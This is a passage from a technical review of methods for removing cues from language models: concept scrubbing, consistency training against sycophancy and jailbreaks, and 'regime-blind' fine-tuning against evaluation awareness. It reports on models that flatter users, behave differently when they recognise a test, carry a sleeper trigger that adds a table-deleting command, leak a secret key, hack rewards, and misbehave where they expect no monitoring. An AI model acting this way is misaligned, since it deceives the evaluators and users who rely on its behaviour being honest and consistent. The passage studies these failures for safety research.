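Every guarantee in this section applies only to the eraser's output vectors, not to earlier layers. TrustCLIP's encoder still produces its original features, and anyone who can run the encoder can read them before the small network changes them.

Linear guarantees don't extend to later layers either. If the next layer squared the first number of each erased point in the four-point example, a linear probe could recover s again. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the erased activations to the second, fit a new eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unmodified model might not work, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

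Scrubbing part-of-speech information from a language model tests how much the model relies on it. Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's loss at predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that also guarantees equal class means raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it damaged more of the other information. The guarantee covers only linear probes, and the study did not settle whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

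The guarantees also hold exactly only for the sample used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the means equal in that sample, but they will differ slightly in new data from the same source and may differ a lot in data from another source. Suppose a new source produced only two of the four points, (3, 4) with s = +1 and (−1, −2) with s = −1. The same eraser would map them to (3, 3) and (−1, −1), and a linear probe could predict s perfectly.

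## Training language models to ignore cues in a prompt

Consistency training, the prompt version of augmentation introduced at the start, trains a model so that a cue in the prompt affects its response less. It changes the model itself, whereas an eraser edits a vector after the model has produced it. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, as a failure of invariance, because adding only the user's opinion to a prompt should not change the answer.

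The model's own behaviour on the clean prompt serves as the training target, so nobody has to supply correct answers. But training also copies any mistakes the model makes on that prompt.

### Matching outputs and matching activations

Let x be the clean prompt and x̃ the same prompt with a cue. Let θ₀ be the model's weights before training and θ its current weights. Bias-augmented consistency training, or output matching for short, samples a response y from the original model given x, then minimises

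−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the response's t-th token. Activation consistency training, or activation matching, minimises the average of

‖h_θ(x̃)[ℓ, t] − h_θ₀(x)[ℓ, t]‖²

over every layer ℓ and every position t in the text that ends both prompts, where h is the vector of activations. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies the method to models that reason in writing before they answer, and limits the loss to shared positions in the same way.

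Because of this limit, the loss does not constrain the activations at the cue's words. Those activations can carry the cue through every layer, and every later position can use them. Even if the loss fell to zero, only the shared part of the prompt would be free of the cue. The first token of the answer would be unaffected by the cue, because the model computes it from the last position of the prompt, but each later token could still use the activations at the cue's words directly.

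A preliminary test by Irpan and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided that answer 49% of the time. When the team overwrote its activations on the prompt at a single layer with those from the same prompt without the suggestion, the figure rose to 65%. Overwriting them at every layer raised it to 86%. The team attributes the remaining 14% to ordinary mistakes or to the model attending to the user's words while writing its answer. Training the model to produce the clean activations itself raised the figure to only 64%.

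### Sycophancy, refusals and lost accuracy

The main experiments covered four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable Google model. The team trained each model on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested it on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer and how accurately it answered MMLU questions without a cue.

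| Model | Avoids wrong answer: before | Activation matching | Output matching | Accuracy: before | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
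| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Both methods raised resistance by about 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models, mostly without loss of accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve, and activation matching reduced its accuracy by more than it raised its resistance. Taking the target responses from the model being trained helped preserve accuracy. When the team instead fine-tuned Gemini on responses from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4%.

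The two methods differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. For training, the team used requests that the model refused when they were put plainly but answered when they came as jailbreaks. These are the results for Gemini:

| Training | Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | Harmful requests answered, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
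|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Output matching almost completely stopped the model from answering the harmful requests in ClearHarm, but it also made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which look harmful. The two sets of harmless requests are small, with 86 and 105 prompts. After this output matching, Gemini's MMLU accuracy was 85.4%, about five points below the untrained model's score in the sycophancy tests. The two Gemma 3 models lost no accuracy.

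The two methods produce similar sycophancy scores but change the model's internals differently. When the team trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs, the activation-matching loss rose, and when they trained it to match activations, the output-matching loss hardly fell. A model can therefore learn to resist a cue without its activations moving towards the clean ones. However, the activation-matching loss measures distance from the original model's activations, not from the trained model's own activations on the clean prompt. The rise may partly reflect general drift from the original model, so it does not show that the trained model separates cued prompts from clean ones more sharply than before.

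### Training on the model's own attempts

In output matching, the target responses are fixed before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained this way tends to memorise the wording of its examples. In their version, the model being trained answers the cued prompt itself at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of that answer:

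δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_θ₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training lowers the average of δₜ, and this average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the answer is a single letter, and the model picks the user's letter 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. When the model picks that letter, δ is log(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1, so training makes the choice less likely. Imran and colleagues' rate matching would also lower the 40% rate, but it doesn't constrain the rest of the response, whereas Han and colleagues' loss covers every token, including any written reasoning.

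Three open models answered MMLU questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user. On average, they gave the suggested answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after output matching and 8.1% after on-policy training. The two methods did about equally well on a fixed set of 100 jailbreak prompts, but on-policy training protected better against attacks that another model had learned to tailor to each target.

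On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. Output matching against sycophancy lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. On-policy training kept the model within about 7 points of its original scores. However, the model must generate new responses throughout training, and the method still depends on the original model behaving well on the clean prompt. Han and colleagues measured only behaviour, not what happens to the cue inside the model.

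### A shared direction, and one that differs

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more internal targets: the attention pattern, meaning how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and the activations inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. They trained five open models against sycophancy and measured how much more often a model gave the user's answer when the prompt contained the user's opinion. On MMLU questions, activation matching left 3% of the original increase, attention matching 8.5%, MLP matching 10% and output matching 95%.

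Output matching looks far worse here than in the work of Irpan and colleagues, who tuned its learning rate separately for each model. The training settings probably account for much of the difference. On a broader test of agreement with users' views, all the methods had little effect. The models sided with the user 90% of the time before training and 78% to 84% afterward.

To see what training had changed, the team compared Gemma 3 4B's activations at the last prompt token before and after training with each method, using 300 cued questions. They averaged the shift from the original model to the trained one to get a direction of change for each method, then compared these directions by cosine similarity.

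In layer 13, the directions learned by the three methods that match internal quantities had an average cosine with one another of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. The direction learned by output matching had a cosine near zero with theirs, and in a deeper layer it pointed partly the opposite way, with cosines of −0.22 to −0.45. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce the shared direction either. All the methods acted through the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. When the team added one method's direction to the original model and then cancelled its effect on the residual stream a few layers later, nearly all the change in the answers disappeared.

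This comparison is weaker for output matching than it looks, because output matching barely changed Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy on MMLU, which was 52.0 points before training and 52.4 after. Its direction therefore comes from a run that did not reduce sycophancy, and a successful run might produce a different one.

The team also copied activations between models, using questions on which the original model gave the user's wrong answer and a model trained on internal quantities gave the right one. Copying a single vector from the activation-matched model's residual stream at layer 26 into the original model recovered 78% of this gain in accuracy. The correction therefore passes through one place in the network. But a vector taken from late in the network, just before the answer, may already contain the trained model's answer. The original model could then output the right letter whether or not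 the vector also contained the user's suggestion.

### Useful hints and cues in new places

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, compares output, activation, attention and rate matching on the same data, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less. The paper then examines how the models respond when the user is right.

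The team took questions that the models got wrong without a hint and added a hint naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points. If users are right more often than chance, their hints contain information about the answer, so the reduced use of hints is a collateral loss, like the flower classifier's loss of colour.

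The training data only partly explains why the models learned to ignore correct hints as well as wrong ones. About 80% of the training hints named a wrong option. Even when a hint was right, the target for output matching was the model's own answer without the hint, which for Gemma disagreed with the hint on 144 of 239 such questions. Making the targets depend on whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the effect for both kinds of hint, instead of limiting it to wrong ones.

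Every training cue came before the question, and the effect often did not carry over to other positions. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, activation and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the cue-following on both models, and output matching made Llama follow the cue more than before. Cues near the end might be stronger, so Gupta and colleagues also compared cues that the original model had followed about equally often. Activation matching on Llama removed 82% of cue-following when these cues came before the answer options and 17% when they came after. The effect of rate matching on Llama depended much less on position. The same seemed true on Gemma, but mostly because that model had come to favour the letter D, which it chose for 54% of questions that had no cue.

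The team also tested a small set of attention heads already known to carry cues to the answer. Attention heads move information between positions. Some of the heads in this set attend from the answer position to the letter that the user named, and others pass its effect on. Resetting these heads in the trained models to their values on the clean prompt removed 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers removed at most 12%. This means that when the trained models still follow a cue, it reaches the answer through much the same heads as before training.

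For activation and attention matching, most of the learned change is earlier in the network than these heads. Copying the trained weights from one of the two blocks of layers before the heads into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. This may mean that training reduces how much of the cue reaches the heads, at least from the position where it appeared in training, but leaves them still able to pass on whatever does reach them.

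### Distress after repeated rejection

Some unwanted behaviour does not come from a phrase that can be removed from the prompt. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, which made its responses sound increasingly distressed. They then trained the model to respond as calmly as it would to the first request alone. The table shows the share of responses at turn 20 that another model scored at least 5 out of 10 for distress.

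| Training | Everyday requests | Trick puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| Output matching | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Activation matching | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Attention matching | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLP matching | 88.8% | 94.7% |

Output matching removed the distress, while the three internal methods clearly increased it on everyday requests. Ordinary fine-tuning also increased distress on those requests, so not all of the increase comes from matching internal quantities. On the puzzles, the share of distressed responses changed little, but the average distress score over the whole conversation rose from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1.

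The team's explanation is that the clean prompt contains only the first request, so the internal losses have nothing suitable to match the rejected answers and the rejections to. Output matching avoids this problem because its target is a calm response, regardless of what produced it.

Training on one problem also changed the model's behavior on others. When the team used MLP matching to train the same model to ignore users' opinions, its average distress score on the puzzles rose from 4.50 to 5.91. Output matching on jailbreaks cut sycophancy to 42% of its original level but hardly changed how often the model answered harmful requests, so it is unclear what the model learned from the jailbreak examples.

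### Copying a fault from the clean prompt

If a model already misbehaves on clean prompts, consistency training can teach it to misbehave on cued prompts too. For example, if a model shows a fault on 70% of clean prompts but only 40% of cued ones, perfect matching would raise the cued rate to 70%. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked plainly.

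Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models with deliberately induced faults. Some had learned reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a test while missing its purpose. Others had learned emergent misalignment, where training on bad advice in a narrow area leads to harmful behaviour in general. Still others relied on misleading clues in restaurant reviews, or confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The table shows the average change in each fault's frequency, in percentage points, over 20 runs per entry.

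| Induced fault | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading clues | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Activation matching reduced sycophancy in only 2 of its 20 runs. Output matching reduced it in 7 of 20, so its average increase in sycophancy is much less certain.

Africa and Mani explain the contrast with earlier results by saying that their sycophantic models often behaved sycophantically on clean prompts too, so training reinforced the behavior. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The clean prompt in their sample pair is an arithmetic question with no opinion in it, so it is unclear what the model could be agreeing with. The effect also depended on the starting model. Averaged over consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models, which had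 only learned to predict text, and fell by 0.2 points in the versions already trained to follow instructions. The danger is therefore greatest for developers who apply consistency training before instruction training.

### What these experiments establish about the cue

None of these experiments trained a new probe to read the cue from a consistency-trained model. Gautam and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a harmful request, but they used models without consistency training.

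The evidence cannot establish that the cue is absent from the activations. The cue's words remain in the prompt, and no loss removes them from the activations at those positions. At the positions that the cued and clean prompts share, activation matching brings the two sets of activations closer together, but a small difference can still be readable, and the injectivity results discussed earlier make an exact match almost impossible. The evidence also cannot establish that the cue is unreadable, because nobody ran probes to test this.

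It does support the claim that the models use the cue less, at least when the cue appears in the position used for training. It is harder to say whether the models make no use of a cue they resist. Resetting the attention heads showed that the cue was present and in use in cases where the trained models still followed it, but did not test the cases where they resisted it. In those cases, the cue might reach the last token without affecting the answer, or most of it might never get there.

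Related work suggests probes could settle this. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes on reasoning models' activations to predict how strongly a model favored the correct answer over the one the user had suggested. The probes explained up to 74% of the variance. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), linear probes trained on base models could still read many pieces of information from the instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to refuse to state them.

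The equivalent test here would use only questions that the trained model answers the same way with and without the cue, and would vary which letter the user suggests. A new probe would then be trained to predict that letter from the activations at the last token of the prompt. If it succeeded on questions it was not trained on, the cue would be readable from those activations even though the answer had not changed.

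## Training language models not to register whether they are being tested

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave with real users. The prediction can fail if the model recognises the test, perhaps from a multiple-choice layout or an artificial scenario, and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. One proposed remedy is to train the model not to register whether it is being tested, using the same kind of adversary that others have used to remove information about an author's gender or which hospital the data came from.

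Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested increased covert behaviour, and inserting such passages reduced it. Tim Hua reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed evaluation awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes gave more misaligned responses. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open models in which similar edits changed the answers only slightly or not at all.

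Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 brought up being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

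*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists suppressing awareness as one possible response, along with making tests more like real use and limiting what models learn about tests during training.

### What "blind" would have to mean

A cue that reveals a test could be absent, unreadable or unused, as defined earlier. The injectivity results make it almost impossible for a cue in the prompt to be strictly absent.

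Even without those results, the content of a test would often reveal that it is a test. Benchmarks contain many more school mathematics problems than ordinary conversations do. To solve a mathematics problem, a model has to represent that the prompt is one, and that information alone makes it more likely that the prompt is a test. Developers can therefore only train a model to ignore evidence of testing beyond what the task itself provides.

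*Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* distinguishes a model that doesn't know it is being tested from one that knows but doesn't change its behaviour. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* trains directly for the second outcome by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents about helping evaluators form accurate beliefs. In five cases, this closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. The training needs no adversary because it doesn't try to hide cues that the model is being tested.

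### Reading awareness from activations

Removing evaluation awareness from a model's activations first requires a way to detect it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. In each layer, they averaged the differences between the last-token activations for the two versions to get a direction.

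They then used each direction as a linear probe to separate real users' requests from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 for every model. Random directions stayed near 0.5.

The team could also examine earlier stages of training for two of the models, both from the Olmo 3 family. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning on example responses and then levelled off. The directions found after fine-tuning and at the two later stages were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

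The probe did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and another model's rating of such mentions never exceeded 0.19, and random directions did about as well. However, adding the probe's direction to the models' activations increased such mentions in several of them.

### The format objection

Test questions and real requests also differ in layout, topic and length, so a probe might be detecting those differences. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate purpose from format in Llama-3.1-8B. She used four sets of prompts: benchmark questions, ordinary chat requests, chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test. She trained one linear probe on only the first two sets, as earlier studies had done, and a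 second, "paired" probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue test | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was evidently detecting the benchmark format. Rewriting chat requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's output.

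The paired probe classified the opening line of every dialogue correctly, which is surprising because these lines contain little to suggest a test. The probe may have learned to recognise the dataset each prompt came from, which makes its success harder to interpret. Devbunova describes the dialogue lines as only a proxy for conversational tests and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

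Models themselves might also use format to detect tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Models with fewer than 5 billion weights cited the format or artificial-looking details in more than 90% of their explanations. Models with around 12 billion did so in about 60%, and more often cited the apparent purpose of the prompt or a remembered benchmark. Written explanations may not match what a model computes. But if small models do rely on format, hiding that cue could also impair other abilities, since a model must recognise a multiple-choice question to answer it with a letter.

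This objection applies less to Heidari and colleagues' probe than to Devbunova's standard probe, because each of Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs keeps the task fixed. But their test prompts still differed in topic, style and length, and comparing the probe with random directions cannot show whether it was responding to those differences.

Noël (2026) argues in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that keeping the task fixed is not enough either. He paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing real use, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. Directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 when he kept the wording and changed the tasks. In four models from the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between a model's size and its awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Differences between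 the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

Noël also examined a dataset that several earlier studies used to score such probes. A classifier that only counted words separated its test prompts from its real ones with an AUC of 0.993. When he shuffled the labels used to build a direction, the direction could no longer represent testing, but its scores were still 70% to 116% as far from chance as the published ones.

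### A model that marks the tests it recognises

A dataset's labels record where a prompt came from, but not whether the model recognised it as a test. To get labels for recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The model added the symbol to its answers to 99.7% of MMLU questions and 14.8% of real users' prompts. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried.

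The team then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four datasets. Another method translates activations into words, and the best of 22 versions reached 0.717. A direction built from 16 pairs of prompts, using the construction that Heidari and colleagues copied, scored 0.485. It reached 0.931 on one dataset, but in that dataset the prompt's opening word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

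Yet steering with that direction increased how often the symbol appeared on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. So a direction can fail as a probe and still affect behaviour that depends on recognising a test.

These probes were trained on the original model's activations, before it learned to use the symbol. A new probe trained on the later model's activations, with the symbol as the label, might do better. Still, developers who relied on the existing probes would have missed many cases in which this model recognised a test.

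### Regime-blind fine-tuning

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried to remove such cues by training. He calls tests and real use two *regimes*, and his method *regime-blind fine-tuning*. He motivates it with a bound on how differently a model can behave in the two:

|risk in tests − risk in real use| ≤ B √(2 I(Z;R))

Risk is the average harm done by the model's actions, and B is the most harm one action can do. Z is everything the model sees, R is the regime (testing or deployment), and I(Z;R) is their mutual information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The bound assumes that the two regimes are equally likely and that the same action is equally harmful in both. It tightens slowly as I(Z;R) falls, so at 0.01 nats the gap in risk between the regimes could still be as much as 14% of B.

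Fine-tuning changes the model but not what it sees, so it cannot change I(Z;R), the mutual information between the model's input Z and the regime R (testing or deployment). The bound can justify the training only if Z is replaced by an internal representation and the regime can affect the model's actions only through that representation.

The training combines an ordinary loss on the answer with gradient reversal, which trains the model to defeat an adversary. The adversary is a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units, and its input is the last token's activations from the output of the model's final block of layers. The strength of the reversed gradient, called the *pressure*, rises steadily from zero over 80 training steps.

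Santos-Grueiro used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and constructed three kinds of failure:

- **Sycophancy.** The prompt describes the user as a scientist or a flat-earther and asks for the shape of the Earth. The failure is to tell the flat-earther that the Earth is flat.
- **A sleeper trigger.** The prompt gives the year as 2025 or 2026 and asks for a database command. The failure is to add a command that deletes a table when the year is 2026.
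- **A data leak.** The prompt either contains a debug tag or does not. The failure is to reveal a secret key when the tag is present.

None of these cues indicates a test. They stand in for one, because each tells the model which of two behaviours to produce.

### Six outcomes

The table gives the approximate pressure at which each change occurred. "Readable" refers to the adversary's own accuracy at identifying the cue.

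| Failure | Model | Behaviour | Cue at the final block | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Qwen | Stops at 0.83 | Falls towards chance at 0.83 | Both fall together |
| Sycophancy | Qwen | Stops only at 1.0 | Falls towards chance at 0.5 | Readability falls first |
| Sleeper trigger | Qwen | Never stops | Stays fully readable | No effect |
| Sleeper trigger | Llama | Stops at 0.56–0.75, then returns | Stays readable, though one caption disagrees | Behaviour changes while the cue stays readable |
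| Sycophancy | Llama | Stops near 0.375, then returns | Becomes unreadable only at much higher pressure | Suppression, then return |
| Data leak | Llama | Stops at 0.44–0.63, returns, then stops again | Rises and falls without a clear collapse | Suppression and return, with unstable training at the top |

In five of the six cases, some level of pressure stopped the failure. Only the data leak in Qwen stopped as the cue became unreadable, which is what the theory would suggest.

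The tests were very small. Santos-Grueiro tested for each failure with one fixed prompt, searched the answer for keywords, and always had the model choose its most likely next token. A model that rated "flat" slightly more likely than "round" would fail 100% of the time, and a slight change in those probabilities could bring the failure rate to zero. Some of the abrupt changes in failure rate may reflect only small shifts like this. The training data for sycophancy was two short texts, each repeated 60 times.

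For sycophancy and the sleeper trigger, the ordinary loss also rewards the failure. For example, the training answer for the flat-earther is that the Earth is flat, so the adversary has to counteract the rest of the training. For the data leak, all the training answers are harmless and none contains the key, so it is unclear how the models learned to reveal it.

Because pressure rose during training, a change at high pressure could also result from more training. Santos-Grueiro planned to check this by retraining at fixed pressures, but he tabulates no separate results from those runs. The pressures he lists for them also don't match the transitions in the main experiment. For example, the listed pressure for sycophancy in Qwen is 0.06, far below both 0.5 and 1.0.

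The paper has other inconsistencies. According to a figure caption, the adversary performed "near chance" while the sleeper trigger was suppressed in Llama, but a table and the main text indicate that it never fell that far. The pressure that ended sycophancy is described as moderate in the abstract but very high in the text on Qwen. These conflicts affect the exact thresholds and how one outcome is interpreted, but the other five patterns don't depend on that caption.

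### Testing the argument for blindness

The argument for forcing a model to be blind has three premises:

1. The unwanted behaviour needs the cue.
2. The cue is at the layer where the adversary looks for it.
3. Removing the cue from that layer removes it everywhere that matters.

In Santos-Grueiro's tasks, the behaviour is meant to depend on the cue, since the paired prompts differ only in that respect. Real models' behaviour may not depend on such a cue. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a broader category of behaviour that doesn't require a model to decide whether it is in a test. For example, a model might follow instructions because a monitor could catch any violation. Hiding the difference between tests and real use would not remove that reason, and the model might still misbehave wherever it expected no monitoring.

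The adversary could read the sleeper trigger almost perfectly at Qwen's final block, but this doesn't show that the model detects the trigger there. Activations that late also reflect the answer the model is about to give. If that answer depends on the trigger, an adversary can infer the trigger from the answer, even if the model detected it many layers earlier.

The layer where actual test cues are most readable seems to vary between models. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found it 56% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, the Qwen model that Santos-Grueiro trained, but within the first 3% of the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions. Noël doubts that this method can locate the layer precisely. When he resampled the test items, the layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. Neither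 study gives a reason to favour the final block.

There is a good reason to choose the final block, because the model computes its next token from the last token's activations there. If those activations contained no information about the cue, the next token could not depend on it. But later tokens can still draw on the cue through the lower layers, as with activation matching.

The sycophancy result in Qwen shows that defeating an adversary does not necessarily remove the cue. At a pressure of 0.5, the adversary could barely detect the cue, but the model kept telling the flat-earther that the Earth was flat until the pressure reached about 1.0. Information about the cue must still have been affecting the answer, either in a form the adversary could not detect or at a position it did not examine. A newly trained probe might have detected it.

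If the table and text are right, the sleeper trigger gives the opposite result in Llama. The model stopped adding the harmful command even though the adversary could still read the year. Stopping this failure therefore did not require making the cue unreadable, which was not enough to stop the other failure.

Singh and Chaudhary's results also suggest that a test cue can affect a model by more than one route. They took 200 prompts that models had confidently classified as tests and tried to change that classification. Steering succeeded 27.0% of the time on average, rewriting the prompt 48.2%, and both together 70.5%. Steering can also change behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, it made a specially trained model act during tests as though it were deployed, so an intervention can be useful without blocking every route.

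Santos-Grueiro suggests that the failures returned in Llama because the model had learned another way to encode the cue. That is possible, but he did not search for the cue in other layers. Unstable training could also explain the failures, by moving the model back and forth across the point where its most likely answer changed.

### Raising the cost without full removal

Santos-Grueiro argues that penalising an easily read cue makes it harder for a model to learn behaviour that depends on it, because training tends to find simple features first. He does not claim to erase the cue, but the model would need a more complicated encoding of it, which takes up capacity and may be less stable as training continues. A modest obstacle might be enough to stop a model from picking up the behaviour by accident.

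The earlier results on image compression suggest that partial removal can help, since training removed most of the interference from compression even though a probe could still detect the compression. A developer who mainly wants a model to behave the same way in tests and in real use might accept a similar result.

Nobody has measured how much harder regime-blind fine-tuning makes it for a model to relearn to depend on the cue. One way would be to retrain the finished model to use the cue again and count how many more examples or training steps it needs than an ordinary model. Higher pressure is not reliably safer, since all three failures returned in Llama as pressure rose. A developer would have to choose the pressure by testing for the failure itself, which is difficult if the failure is unknown.

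Santos-Grueiro hopes the method can also protect against unknown triggers, because any trigger that works by signalling real use would lose its effect. His experiments don't test this, because in each one the adversary learned from examples labelled with the exact cue that controlled the failure.

Some differences between settings should affect a model's behaviour. A debug tag might be a good reason to give more technical detail, and a model trained to ignore the tag could no longer make that adjustment. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that performance may suffer on tasks that depend on deployment conditions.

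Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model may keep the signal but learn to represent it in a way the probe can't detect.
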